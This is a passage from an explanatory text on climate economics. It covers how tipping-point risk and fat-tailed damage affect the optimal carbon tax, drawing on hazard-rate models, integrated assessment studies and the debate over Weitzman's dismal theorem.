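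The abattoir could learn in the same way. Suppose it raises its output gradually and sees at once if the damage occurs, but cannot undo it. If we ignore the time this takes, it should stop at about 11.8 units if nothing has happened, well below the 15 that was best when it had to choose its output only once. If the damage occurs before then, the abattoir should expand to 20. The right tax is about 8.2 while the river is intact and zero afterwards, and the expected net benefit rises from 112.5 to about 127.

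With a hidden threshold, the tax also depends on when the temperature will peak. If the world is going to pass 2°C next year in any case, a little extra warming this year brings forward some of next year's risk. If there is a threshold there, the world crosses it a year sooner and suffers one more year of damage. Extra warming at the peak is much worse because it takes the world to temperatures it would otherwise never have reached, and crossing a threshold there causes damage in all later years. In Wiskich's calculations, the catastrophe part of today's tax is therefore lower if the peak is further away, and it drops to zero once the temperature has peaked for good.

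The tax can start to decline even earlier. Wiskich (2019), in *The optimal carbon tax with a tipping climate and peak temperature*, lets emissions respond to the tax and finds that the tax falls as a share of output both before the temperature peaks and during a long period at the peak. The tax grows more slowly when the planner can see that no catastrophe has occurred than when one could have begun unnoticed. The planner then knows that the world is not already in the damaged state, where each tonne does far more harm. As long as the temperature is well below the upper limit, this good news outweighs the effect Lemoine and Traeger found, that each safe step makes the next one riskier.

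Marginal damage has two values at the highest temperature reached so far, because the next unit of emissions would raise the temperature to an untested level, whereas the last unit did not. Lemoine and Traeger show that if the climate responded to emissions immediately, the best policy would hold the temperature at this level for most of a century. With a realistic delay between emissions and warming, this plateau disappears because one year's emissions have little effect on the next year's temperature. Wiskich finds a long plateau even with a delay, so whether one appears also depends on other features of the model.

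If the world stops adding to its stock of carbon dioxide, the danger from a hidden threshold ends once the delayed warming has occurred, whereas a hazard that depends on the stock stops growing but falls only if the stock is reduced. A history without a catastrophe is consistent with both kinds of risk. According to Wiskich, the better description depends on the tipping event and may be a combination of the two.

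### When a greater danger justifies less restraint

In the tax formula, a higher marginal hazard raises the tax and a higher hazard rate lowers it. If the hazard rate in the example were 7.5 per cent instead of 2.5 per cent, with the same marginal hazard and the same loss, the combined rate would be 10 per cent. The catastrophe part of the tax would fall to $50 a tonne, because avoiding a tonne of emissions is worth less if the catastrophe will probably happen soon anyway.

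This effect is strongest when the catastrophe destroys everything. Polasky and colleagues compare it to a person with a high risk of death, who has less reason to save for old age. They consider a fishery that could either collapse, killing all the fish, or shift to a state in which the fish survive but grow more slowly. In each case, the hazard rate may be fixed or may increase as the stock of fish shrinks.

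If the risk of collapse is fixed, the manager should fish more heavily, because fish left in the sea may die before anyone catches them. Suppose the stock grows by s(1 − s) a year, where s is its size as a share of the natural maximum. Leaving one more unit of fish in the sea then adds 1 − 2s to growth. With no risk of collapse, the best stock is the one at which this return equals the interest rate. At 5 per cent interest, that is 47.5 per cent of the maximum. A 5 per cent yearly risk of collapse raises the required return to 10 per cent, so the best stock falls to 45 per cent.

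If the catastrophe only slows growth, a fixed hazard rate doesn't change how many fish the manager should leave in the sea, because the surviving fish can still be sold at the same price. If heavier fishing makes slower growth more likely, the manager should always leave more fish. The result is ambiguous only when overfishing makes a collapse more likely, because the manager then has a reason to protect the stock and a reason to use it up, and either can be stronger. The clear results in the other cases rely on a constant price and constant cost of fishing, which Polasky and colleagues assume for simplicity.

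Even when a catastrophe would not destroy everything, a lower hazard rate can call for a higher tax. In one version of their model, Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw halve the hazard rate at every level of the carbon stock, which also halves the marginal hazard, and the best tax rises slightly. They explain that the lower hazard rate gives future losses more weight. A catastrophe also causes a larger loss when the world is otherwise safer.

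Wiskich describes a related "inevitability" effect. If the catastrophe can happen only once, a forecast of higher temperatures lowers today's tax, because the catastrophe is then more likely to have happened before today's emissions matter. The lower tax would itself raise temperatures, so a regulator who expects policy to fail could calculate a low tax that helps make it fail, much as the regulator who arrived after the brewery had closed measured no marginal damage. The remedy is again to compare whole paths of emissions and calculate the tax along the best one. A high hazard justifies less restraint only to the extent that no affordable policy can reduce it.

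### Saving for the catastrophe

The best tax usually leaves some risk of catastrophe, so society also has to prepare for one. In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (2015), *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth*, the catastrophe permanently lowers productivity, and consumption falls abruptly. Additional capital softens the fall. Since a dollar is worth more to people who have just become poorer, capital has a value as insurance as well as its ordinary return. The extra return is

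θ = H × (U′ after / U′ before − 1),

where U′ is marginal utility, the value of one more dollar of consumption. In their main calculations, marginal utility varies with the inverse square of consumption. If consumption would fall by 20 per cent, a dollar would be worth 1/0.8², or about 1.56 times as much afterwards. With a hazard rate of 2.5 per cent, society should then save as if capital earned an extra 1.4 per cent a year. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw suggest that private savers may do this on their own, but that if they do not, the government should subsidise capital.

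Saving and the carbon tax serve different purposes. If emissions don't affect the hazard rate and do no ordinary damage, the right tax is zero, but extra saving is still worthwhile. That saving adds capital, which increases energy use. In the version with a constant hazard rate, precautionary saving raises the long-run stock of carbon by about 6 per cent. When emissions do affect the hazard rate, a tax is also needed to limit this side effect.

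The threat of catastrophe is sometimes a reason to save less. If the catastrophe would destroy everything, including capital, θ becomes −H. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw also point out that θ can be negative if the catastrophe's effects are slow to arrive.

Governments can also invest in specific protection, such as sea walls. In de Zeeuw and Zemel's model, the option to adapt makes higher emissions optimal even before any protection is built, because the catastrophe will do less damage when it comes. In the tax formula, protection reduces L.

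### What a regulator would have to know

No one can observe the marginal hazard directly. In the worked example, an additional trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide would raise the hazard rate from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent a year. By a rough calculation, distinguishing these two rates from experience alone would take more than two thousand years of records from each of two similar planets, and both planets would have to recover after every catastrophe. The H′L part of the tax is proportional to the marginal hazard, so if the true marginal hazard were a tenth of the assumed one, that part would fall from $100 a tonne to $10.

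The right price depends on how much each extra tonne raises the hazard rate, so even a good estimate of the rate itself would not be enough. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw compare their straight-line hazard with a curved one that has the same values at 826 billion tonnes of carbon and at twice that amount. The curve's marginal hazard is zero at the lower stock and twice the straight line's at the higher stock. Two experts could therefore agree on the risk today and on the risk after a doubling, but disagree about the harm done by the next tonne. With no ordinary damage, the best long-run tax is more than twice as high for the curve as for the straight line.

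It is also hard to assign probabilities to the location of a hidden threshold. Lemoine and Traeger call their own probabilities "by necessity, guesstimates". They also consider a planner who dislikes risks with poorly known probabilities more than risks with well-known ones. This dislike increases the marginal-hazard part of the tax when the hazard is small. It can reduce that part when the hazard is large, because the planner may prefer to keep wealth for the world after the catastrophe than spend it on slightly improving the odds.

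The formula also requires a finite loss, L. If L is infinite, any positive marginal hazard, however small, makes the tax infinite. But Wiskich notes that the tax stays finite even with an infinite loss if the threshold is hidden and the temperature has stopped reaching new highs, because the marginal hazard is then zero.

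## What tipping points add to the carbon price in climate models

To estimate how much the risk of tipping should add to a carbon tax, economists have built tipping points into computer models of the climate and the world economy. In some models this raises the tax by a few per cent, and in one it makes the tax nearly eight times as high.

Most of this work extends DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which William Nordhaus introduced in 1992. In DICE, production causes emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and warming reduces output by a percentage that grows smoothly with temperature. A planner divides output among consumption, investment and cutting emissions. The original model contains no tipping points and no risk.

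Researchers use such models to calculate two different prices. One is the optimal tax, which they find by letting the planner cut emissions in response to the danger. The other is a social cost of carbon, which they find by adding one tonne to a fixed emissions path and measuring the extra damage. This second price is not necessarily the right tax. The prices below are per tonne of carbon dioxide. Several of the papers give prices per tonne of carbon, which are 3.67 times as high.

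### Optimal taxes with one tipping point

Lemoine and Traeger put their hidden temperature threshold into DICE. Crossing it changes how the climate responds to emissions, rather than destroying output directly. In one version, a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warms the world by 4, 5 or 6°C instead of 3°C. In another, the land and oceans take up carbon dioxide 25, 50 or 75 per cent more slowly. The best tax for 2015 rises from about $10 to $13.50 in the 6°C case and to $14 when uptake slows by 75 per cent. Across the main cases, the near-term tax is up to 45 per cent higher than without a threshold.

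Peak warming falls from 3.3°C to 2.8°C with the most sensitive climate and to 3.0°C with the weakest carbon sinks. Tipping points add a few dollars to the tax in 2015, which is too little to lower peak warming this much by itself, but they raise the tax by a larger percentage later in the century.

Lontzek, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points*, used a version of DICE called DSICE, in which each degree of warming since 2000 adds 0.25 percentage points to the yearly probability of tipping. They derived this figure from a survey of experts. Tipping lowers world output by 10 per cent, a loss that builds up over 50 years. In the model, the probability that tipping has occurred is about 2.5 per cent by 2050, 13.5 per cent by 2100 and 48 per cent by 2200.

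These assumptions, which Lontzek and colleagues consider conservative, raise the best carbon tax for 2005 by about half, from $10 to $15. The higher tax delays the expected date of tipping from 2214 to 2234. If the tipping event is fast and very damaging, the tax more than triples.

The extra tax grows by only 0.8 per cent a year, about half as fast as the tax without a tipping point, so it makes the most difference at the start. Lontzek and colleagues compare it to an insurance premium. Cutting emissions reduces the risk to future output as well as the expected loss, so it is worth more than its expected return. Earlier modellers had imitated tipping points by making DICE's damage curve steeper, which makes the extra tax grow quickly and leaves most of the effort until later.

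Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015) also used DSICE in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, but assumed a smaller loss, averaging 5 per cent of output, and a somewhat higher hazard. With the planner's preferences held fixed, the tipping point doubles the 2005 carbon price from $26 to $52. They describe $52 as five times the price without a tipping point, but the $10 they compare it with comes from a run in which the planner also gives less weight to the future. When they add uncertainty about economic growth, the tipping point again doubles the price, from $17 to $34.

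In this model the optimal tax equals the social cost of carbon until emissions reach zero. After that, the tax only has to be high enough to keep emissions at zero, while the harm from another tonne may be much greater than the tax. In the main tipping case, the probability that emissions reach zero by 2125 is about 75 per cent.

### Five tipping points that affect one another

The largest increase comes from *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, 2016), which combines five events in the DSICE model: the Atlantic overturning circulation (the currents that carry warm water north) reorganises, Greenland's ice sheet melts, West Antarctica's collapses, the Amazon rainforest dies back, and El Niño becomes more persistent. Each event permanently lowers world output by 5 to 15 per cent, more slowly for the ice sheets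 than for the ocean currents.

The optimal carbon price for 2010 rises from $15 to $116. Emissions stop by 2050 and warming stays below 1.5°C. The probability that at least one of the five events begins by 2100 falls from 46 per cent in the model without the extra policy to 11 per cent.

Under DICE's own preferences, the tipping points would raise the price only from $15 to $28, which is less than half of the total increase in proportional terms. Cai and colleagues also adopted preferences that give future losses more weight. That change alone raises the price from $15 to $36, and the tipping points then multiply it by 3.2.

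Interactions between tipping points have little effect on the initial carbon price, which would be $109 without them. They matter more once one has tipped. If Greenland's ice sheet tips first, its meltwater makes the Atlantic circulation more likely to tip, and the price jumps. If the Atlantic circulation tips first, the price falls because the planner can no longer prevent the worst of the five events. It stays above $110, since the other four could still happen. The sharp price drop after a single catastrophe is therefore a poor guide when one catastrophe can trigger another.

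Cai and colleagues call the size of the losses "the most problematic and debatable part" of their assumptions. The low temperature path is also probably too easy to reach, because the model's planner cuts emissions by 56 per cent at once at a relatively low cost, and its ocean absorbs too much carbon.

### Eight tipping points on a fixed path

In *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (2021), Dietz, Rising and colleagues identified 52 economic studies of tipping points, 21 of which represented the physical processes. They rebuilt eight tipping points from this literature in a single model. They used a fixed, middle-of-the-road emissions scenario rather than looking for an optimal tax. They ran the model with and without an extra pulse of carbon dioxide in 2020, and repeated this for 10,000 random draws of the uncertain quantities.

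The eight tipping points together raise the average social cost of carbon from $52 to $65.

| Tipping point | Main effect in the model | Change in the social cost of carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Methane from frozen seabed deposits | More warming | +13.1% |
| Thawing permafrost | More warming | +8.4% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | Higher seas | +2.9% |
| Greenland ice sheet | Higher seas | +1.8% |
| Indian summer monsoon | Floods and droughts in India | +1.3% |
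| Amazon dieback | More carbon dioxide | +0.1% |
| Slower Atlantic circulation | Less warming in some countries | −1.4% |
| Loss of sea ice and snow | Less warming in the long run | −1.7% |
| All eight | | +24.5% |

Two of the tipping points lower the cost. A slower Atlantic circulation carries less heat to north-western Europe, which offsets some of the warming there. Modelling the loss of sea ice and snow lowers the cost relative to standard climate models, which already include a constant amount of extra warming from melting for each degree of temperature rise. In reality, this effect weakens as the ice runs out.

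The estimates also have a long upper tail. In a wider set of runs, Dietz and colleagues varied the emissions scenario, the damage assumptions and the preferences as well. Tipping points then raised the social cost of carbon by 42.8 per cent on average, and at least doubled it in about 10 per cent of the runs. The largest single contribution, from methane escaping from the seabed, is especially uncertain. It raises the social cost of carbon by 4 to 49 per cent, depending on how much methane escapes.

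### The dispute over the size of the damage

In the same model, the eight tipping points lower world consumption by only about 1 per cent at 3°C of warming and 1.4 per cent at 6°C. In their 2022 letter *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled*, Keen, Lenton and colleagues called these losses inconceivably small, because the world was last 6°C warmer about 40 million years ago. They also objected to the result for the Atlantic circulation, because other research predicts a catastrophic fall in food production if it stops.

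Much of the letter concerns harms without a market price, such as the loss of species. Dietz and colleagues had tested these with an older formula, in which the loss grows with the square of warming and reaches 2 per cent at 2.5°C. Keen and colleagues pointed out that the 2 per cent figure came from environmental spending in the mid-1990s, when warming was 0.5°C. If the curve passed through 2 per cent at 0.5°C instead, it would reach total loss at about 3.5°C rather than nearly 18°C.

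In *Reply to Keen et al*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022) answered that the 1.4 per cent is only what tipping points add to the much larger damage from warming itself. Most of their results leave out the formula for non-market harms, but including it only raises the increase from 24.5 to 26.9 per cent. They also said that the proposed correction treats all American environmental spending in the 1990s as a response to climate change.

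The reply is convincing about the formula but does not answer the objection about the Atlantic. The model represents a slower circulation only through its effect on national temperatures. Dietz and colleagues had listed changes in rainfall, wind and marine life among the missing effects, and they agree that their estimates are probably too low. The 24.5 per cent is best understood as covering only the effects that economists had managed to model by 2021.

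### Why the estimates differ

Cai and colleagues ran their model with one tipping point under 2,430 combinations of assumptions, so readers can change one assumption at a time. The table starts with an event that reduces output by 10 per cent and takes five years to unfold. Each degree of warming adds 0.45 percentage points to its yearly probability.

| Change to the starting case | Price with the tipping point | Price without it | Ratio |
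|---|---|---|---|
| None | $131 | $26 | 5.1 |
| Loss of 2.5% of output instead of 10% | $41 | $26 | 1.6 |
| 200 years to unfold instead of 5 | $71 | $26 | 2.8 |
| 0.25 points per degree instead of 0.45 | $99 | $26 | 3.9 |
| Risk aversion of 0.5 instead of 10 | $101 | $26 | 3.9 |
| Less weight on the future | $30 | $10 | 2.9 |

Among the combinations the paper lists, the price ranges from $11 for a mild, slow and unlikely event to $223 for a severe, fast one when the planner is very risk-averse.

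The studies disagree most about how much economic loss each tipping point causes, and they have the least evidence for it. Dietz and colleagues find that a slower Atlantic circulation saves money, whereas Cai and colleagues treat its tipping as the most damaging of their five events. For Amazon dieback, both studies assume the same release of carbon, equal to about five years of emissions from fossil fuels and industry. But Cai and colleagues also assume that the dieback lowers world output by at least 5 per cent, a loss that Dietz and colleagues do not include.

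The increase also depends on whether warming reduces the economy's output or slows its growth. Dietz and colleagues give both equal weight. If all the damage affected growth, tipping points would add 87 per cent to a social cost of carbon that would already be thousands of dollars. They say in their reply that the latest evidence does not support this extreme case.

In the table, slowing the event from 5 years to 200 cuts the amount the tipping point adds to the carbon price from $105 to $45. Lontzek and colleagues find the same pattern and conclude that the price is too high in models where the whole loss happens at once. Ice sheets add little to the price in most studies, partly because they shrink slowly. Greenland's ice matters more in the five-event model, mainly because its meltwater affects the Atlantic.

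**How the risk of tipping depends on warming.** In DSICE the risk lasts as long as the world stays hot, whereas in Lemoine and Traeger's model only further warming creates a risk. Cai (2020), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*, objects that this makes the risk zero in any year without warming, however hot the world already is, although there is evidence that the West Antarctic ice sheet has begun to collapse. Cai also objects that the model makes tipping certain by 4.27°C, when the surveyed experts did not consider it certain even for warming of 4 to 8°C.

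Cai helped to build DSICE, the rival model, and the criticism is only partly fair. If the threshold is a fixed temperature, the risk of crossing it ends when warming ends. Lemoine and Traeger also tried upper limits for the threshold from 3 to 9°C. But their probabilities, unlike those in DSICE, do not come from expert surveys.

**Attitudes to risk and to the future.** DICE uses one number both for the planner's dislike of risk and for the dislike of inequality between a poorer present and a richer future. Cai and colleagues separate the two, and most of the effect on the price comes from the attitude to the future. Without risk, the discount rate is

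ρ + g/ψ,

where ρ is impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption and ψ is the planner's willingness to accept unequal consumption over time. Suppose impatience is 1.5 per cent and growth 2 per cent. Raising ψ from DICE's 0.69 to the 1.5 that Cai and colleagues prefer lowers the discount rate from 4.4 to 2.8 per cent. A loss of $100 a century from now is then worth about $6 today instead of just over $1.

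In the five-event model, this change raises the price from $28 to $104, even though the planner in that run is less risk-averse than the one in DICE. Raising risk aversion to the level that Cai and colleagues infer from share prices adds only another $12.

They also base the value of 1.5 on financial data, but experts on discounting tend to choose lower values. In a survey that Cai (2025) cites in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, the median answer was equivalent to a ψ of 1, and the answers varied widely. Under DICE's preferences, five tipping points should roughly double the carbon price, not multiply it by eight.

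### Newer models and tax rules

The dollar figures in these studies are now dated. Nordhaus and Lint Barrage replaced DICE's climate module in the 2023 version, and Cai reports that other researchers found the module in the 2016 version badly calibrated. The percentage increases are more useful than the prices, but applying them still requires a starting price, and the estimates in Tol's database vary very widely. In a November 2025 review, Cai still presents the DSICE results as evidence that tipping points can raise the price substantially.

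Kübler, Scheidegger and Surbek (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules*, studied how a practical tax should respond to a tipping point. They trained neural networks to solve a model with twelve overlapping generations under many possible taxes, then searched for the best one. They considered only simple rules, in which the tax is a linear function of variables the government can observe.

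A tax based on cumulative emissions alone reduces average warming after 150 years from about 3°C to 2.7°C. It raises overall welfare by the equivalent of a 1.6 per cent increase in consumption, but some of the earliest generations lose up to 5 per cent. If the government must share out the revenue so that no generation loses, the best tax is much lower and the gain shrinks to 0.42 per cent. Letting the tax also depend on the carbon intensity of production and the distance to a tipping point raises the gain only to 0.45 per cent.

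This is weak evidence against a tax that responds to an approaching threshold. The model's tipping point is a drifting temperature at which damage becomes steep, and crossing it does not move the world into a different state. The requirement that every generation gain also keeps the tax low under either rule. In the shallow lake, which could flip into a different state, a tax that rose with the phosphorus could do better than a constant one. A regulator can measure phosphorus, but nobody can yet measure how far the Atlantic circulation is from tipping.

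## Fat-tailed damage and the dismal theorem

Most estimates of the harm from tipping points are averages, like the one Dietz and colleagues took over thousands of model runs. An average is a sound basis for a tax only if it approaches a fixed value as the analyst adds runs. If very large losses are not rare enough, a few extreme runs keep pushing the average up. The expected damage then has no finite value, so no tax rate can equal it.

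### Thin and fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution is the part that covers extreme outcomes. A tail is thin if the probability of exceeding a given level falls exponentially or faster as that level rises, as in the bell-shaped normal distribution. It is fat if the probability falls more slowly, as in a Pareto (or power-law) distribution, where it falls in proportion to a negative power of the level.

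In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), the economist Martin Weitzman fits a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50 per cent chance that sensitivity exceeds 3°C and a 15 per cent chance that it exceeds 4.5°C.

| Climate sensitivity above | Normal distribution | Power law |
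|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 1 in 7 | 1 in 7 |
| 6°C | 1 in 50 | 1 in 17 |
| 10°C | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 71 |
| 12°C | 1 in 3.3 billion | 1 in 125 |

At 12°C, the probability under the power law is more than 25 million times as high. Evidence about the middle of the range does little to show which distribution is right.

When warming has a fat-tailed distribution, expected damage is infinite only if damage rises fast enough with warming. In this power law, doubling the warming divides the probability of exceeding it by about 8. If damage rises with the square of warming, each doubling multiplies the damage by 4, so more extreme outcomes add less and less to the average, which is finite. If damage rises with the fourth power, each doubling multiplies it by 16, so more extreme outcomes add more and more, and the average is infinite.

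### Weitzman's theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that limited knowledge tends to give catastrophic climate damage a fat tail. He called this result the dismal theorem. The model compares the present with a future about two centuries away. Consumption today is set to 1, and future consumption after climate damage is C.

Let V be the amount of today's consumption that society would give up to be certain of one more unit in the future. V converts future harm into today's money, so if a tonne of carbon dioxide is certain to reduce future consumption by $1, the right tax on that tonne is V dollars.

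Weitzman assumes constant relative risk aversion, which means that marginal utility is C^(−η), where η measures risk aversion. The inverse-square rule that van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw used is the case in which η is 2. With β as the weight that society gives to the future,

V = βE[C^(−η)] = βE[e^(−ηY)], where Y = ln C.

Suppose that Y has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. If both are known, V is finite:

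V = β exp(−ημ + η²s²/2).

But nobody knows s, which reflects how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases and how strongly welfare responds to the climate. People have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, n. In the model, they start with a prior density for s proportional to s^(−k), which allows arbitrarily large values, and update it with the data.

The resulting distribution of Y is an average of normal curves of every possible width. The widest curves get little weight, but they account for most of the probability far from the centre. The average is a Student t distribution, with a density proportional to

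[1 + (y − μ)²/(nν)]^(−(n+k)/2),

where ν is the variance in the data. It looks much like a normal curve near the centre but has fat tails. With nine observations and k = 1, the probability of an outcome at least five observed standard deviations below the mean is about 4 in 10,000. If the observed standard deviation were known to be exactly right, the probability would be 3 in 10 million.

To see why V is now infinite, let u = μ − y be the distance below the mean. When u is large, the density is roughly proportional to u^(−(n+k)), while marginal utility is proportional to e^(ηu). The worst outcomes therefore contribute to V in proportion to

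∫ e^(ηu) u^(−(n+k)) du,

where u has no upper limit. An exponential eventually grows faster than any power shrinks, so the integral is infinite. More data increase n, but no finite n is enough. Weitzman shows that the normal curve is not essential either. The outcomes could even have strict limits for each value of s, because s itself could be arbitrarily large.

More data lower the level of consumption at which the problem begins. Suppose the observed standard deviation of Y is 0.5 and η is 2. With nine observations, the integrand starts to rise once consumption falls below about 1 per cent of its median, but with 99 the threshold is 3 × 10⁻²² of the median, which has no economic meaning. The infinity comes from consumption levels at which nobody could survive, so the model needs a lower limit on consumption.

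### A limit based on the value of a life

Weitzman sets a floor, m, below which people die, and gives death a utility of zero. He links the floor to the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If people would pay $1,000 to reduce the risk by 1 in 10,000, the value is $10 million.

Let v be this value as a multiple of yearly consumption. If η is 2, utility is 1/m − 1/C. At today's consumption of 1, utility is 1/m − 1 and marginal utility is 1. A small extra risk of death, q, therefore costs q(1/m − 1) in utility, and extra consumption of vq makes up for it. Setting the two equal gives

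m = 1/(1 + v).

Weitzman puts v at roughly 100 for an individual, which makes the floor about 1 per cent of today's consumption. For the survival of civilisation, v might be much higher, and at 1,000 the floor is 0.1 per cent. In the formal version of the dismal theorem, V grows without limit as v does, however much data people have.

Any v makes V finite, but the choice of v matters a great deal. Suppose a catastrophe that would kill everyone has a probability of 0.5 per cent. Society would pay 33 per cent of its consumption to remove the risk if v is 100, 83 per cent if v is 1,000 and 98 per cent if v is 10,000. Studies of what people pay to reduce their own risk of death cannot show which value is right for the end of civilisation.

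### What this means for a tax

The effect on a tax is easiest to see in the model in Pindyck's *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010). Warming of T degrees reduces consumption from 1 to 1/(1 + T), so with η at 2, marginal utility is (1 + T)². Pindyck compares a thin-tailed exponential distribution for T with a fat-tailed Pareto distribution. Under both, the chance of warming of at least 4.5°C is about 10 per cent. He then assumes that marginal utility stops rising at some temperature, because an extra dollar has a finite value even to a starving person.

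Suppose again that one tonne of emissions does exactly $1 of harm in the future. Pindyck's formulas, which include no discounting or economic growth, lead to these taxes:

| Warming at which marginal utility stops rising | Consumption left | Tax with a thin tail | Tax with a fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 17% | $10.40 | $7.90 |
| 10°C | 9% | $12.60 | $12.80 |
| 20°C | 5% | $13.00 | $20.80 |
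| 50°C | 2% | $13.00 | $39.30 |
| No limit | | $13.00 | Infinite |

With the thin tail, the tax hardly changes once the limit is above 10°C. With the fat tail, it triples between 10°C and 50°C, although the harm per tonne is still $1. The tax depends on where the analyst cuts off the tail, and data on ordinary damage do not help the analyst choose that point. For this reason, Weitzman (2010) regards limits on greenhouse gases mainly as insurance against extreme warming.

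Pindyck draws a different lesson from the same model. If marginal utility stops rising before about 10°C, the thin-tailed distribution justifies the higher tax because it gives more probability to moderate warming. Raising the mean of that distribution from 2°C to 3°C would increase its tax from $13 to $25. In his view, the whole distribution matters, and the debate has focused too much on whether the tail is fat.

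Weitzman replies that infinity is a "side show", and that the real problem is how much the answer depends on details nobody can check. The table supports both Weitzman and Pindyck. The thin-tailed tax can be higher, as Pindyck argues, but its main uncertainty is about average warming, and ordinary evidence can reduce that uncertainty. The fat-tailed tax also depends on conditions far beyond anything people have observed.

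Running a computer model many times does not avoid this problem. As Weitzman points out, almost every random run misses the rare disasters that account for most of the expected loss. Modellers also tend to leave out the worst cases. He thinks a credible simulation would have to include losses of 99 per cent of consumption or more.

Pindyck also objects that climate change is only one of several possible catastrophes. If there were twelve, and society would give up a tenth of its income to avoid each one on its own, avoiding them all would cost 120 per cent of income. The amount society would pay to prevent any one of them must therefore fall. Weitzman himself lists several comparable threats, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems, but answers that they are no reason to ignore the climate's fat tail.

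### How much risk aversion the theorem needs

Nordhaus, the creator of DICE, was also sceptical. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. With Weitzman's utility function and no floor, society would pay this even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10²⁰, because the function treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. The floor answers this objection by making the loss finite. If v is 1,000, removing a risk of 1 in 10¹⁰ is worth a ten-millionth of consumption, or $10 million in a world that consumes $100 trillion a year.

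Nordhaus also argues that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat or risk aversion is very high. In his simplified version, the probability that consumption falls below a small level c is proportional to c^a, where a smaller a means a fatter tail. Expected marginal utility is then infinite only if risk aversion, η, is at least a.

In Weitzman's version, any positive risk aversion is enough for the dismal theorem to hold, because the power law applies to the logarithm of consumption. Under Nordhaus's power law, which applies to consumption itself, an exponent of 3 makes a 99.99 per cent loss of consumption a million times less likely than a 99 per cent loss. When the power law applies to the logarithm, even an exponent of 9 makes the larger loss only about 500 times less likely.

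To see which is more realistic, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1 per cent of the ten-year periods, mostly because of wars and swings in commodity prices. The exponent was about 4.2 for all disasters and 2.4 for falls of more than 70 per cent. Nordhaus takes 3 as a representative value and concludes that η would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to hold, which is higher than economists usually observe.

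The evidence is less reassuring than this suggests. Nordhaus estimates the exponent of the probability but then treats it as the exponent of the density, which is lower by one. The threshold for η is therefore 3, or about 2.4 for the largest disasters. According to Pindyck, economists' estimates of η range from 1.5 to 4. National disasters are also an imperfect guide to a global one, because a ruined country can still trade with others or receive aid.

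### Limits on what can happen

The theorem also fails if the uncertain quantity has a known maximum. Nordhaus credits a rigorous proof of this to Christopher Costello and colleagues. To estimate a maximum for climate sensitivity, he uses Antarctic ice cores, which show how temperature and carbon dioxide moved together over 400,000 years. Warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the correlation overstates how much carbon dioxide warms the planet and therefore gives an upper bound. Nordhaus estimates this bound at about 11°C and suggests cutting off the distribution at around 12°C.

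Weitzman had anticipated this argument. Even if the temperature has a maximum, he wrote, nobody knows how much damage such high temperatures would do. In Pindyck's model, warming of 12°C makes a dollar 169 times as valuable as today. DICE's damage curve implies a loss of 26 per cent at that temperature, which makes a dollar only 1.8 times as valuable. A temperature limit makes both figures finite, but they still differ greatly.

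Nordhaus also questions the theorem's account of learning, in which people start with almost no knowledge and add a few observations. Scientists also use physics to estimate climate sensitivity. Weitzman accepts that a strong enough initial belief makes V finite, but it must make the probability of large values of s fall faster than any power of s. He adds that V then depends on this belief, which nobody can test in the range that matters.

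### The value of the first unit

V is the value of the first small unit of secure future consumption. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange have objected that such a marginal value does not show how much society should pay in total. Suppose that future consumption is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that utility is ln C. Then

V = E[1/C] = ∫₀¹ dC/C,

which is infinite. Yet if society could add a guaranteed 0.01 to future consumption, it would pay only 5.5 per cent of today's consumption for it. If each unit saved today provided one unit in the future, the best policy would be to save about 31 per cent. Once consumption cannot fall below the amount saved, the value of another unit is finite.

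This is a good answer to the idea that the theorem requires society to give up everything. But it does not provide a usable tax, because cutting emissions only makes some disasters less likely and does not guarantee anyone a minimum level of consumption. In Weitzman's own model, expected utility is also infinitely negative, so society would pay almost anything for a guaranteed minimum if it would otherwise have none.

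Nordhaus makes the related point that the theorem contains no policy. If nobody could stop the worst asteroids, they would not affect the best policy, however bad they might be. To apply the same distinction to a tax, let total harm be A + Bq, where q is emissions and A and B are uncertain. If only A has an infinite average, expected harm is infinite but the right tax is still the average of B. The tax becomes infinite only if B, the harm done by one more tonne, has an infinite average. Weitzman's argument therefore depends on the plausible but unproven claim that emissions make the worst outcomes more likely or more severe.

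### Welfare when everyone's loss is finite

Pindyck's remedy is to limit the marginal utility of consumption, but this may not be enough when an analyst combines many people's welfare. The economist Antony Millner shows that society can rate a catastrophe as infinitely bad even if every individual's utility is bounded.

For example, suppose that each person's utility lies between 0 for death and 1 for a very good life. To give priority to the worst off, society adds up the logarithms of these utilities. Nobody can lose more than 1 unit of utility, but the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a single death is an infinite loss to society.

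Millner also argues that the usual welfare functions of climate economics cannot properly handle catastrophes that change the size of the population. He proposes an alternative, based on recent work in population ethics, under which catastrophes have less influence on total welfare. A tax based on his framework would probably be less sensitive to the tail, but using it would first require justifying this way of valuing lives that never come into existence.

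### When the remedy has a fat tail too

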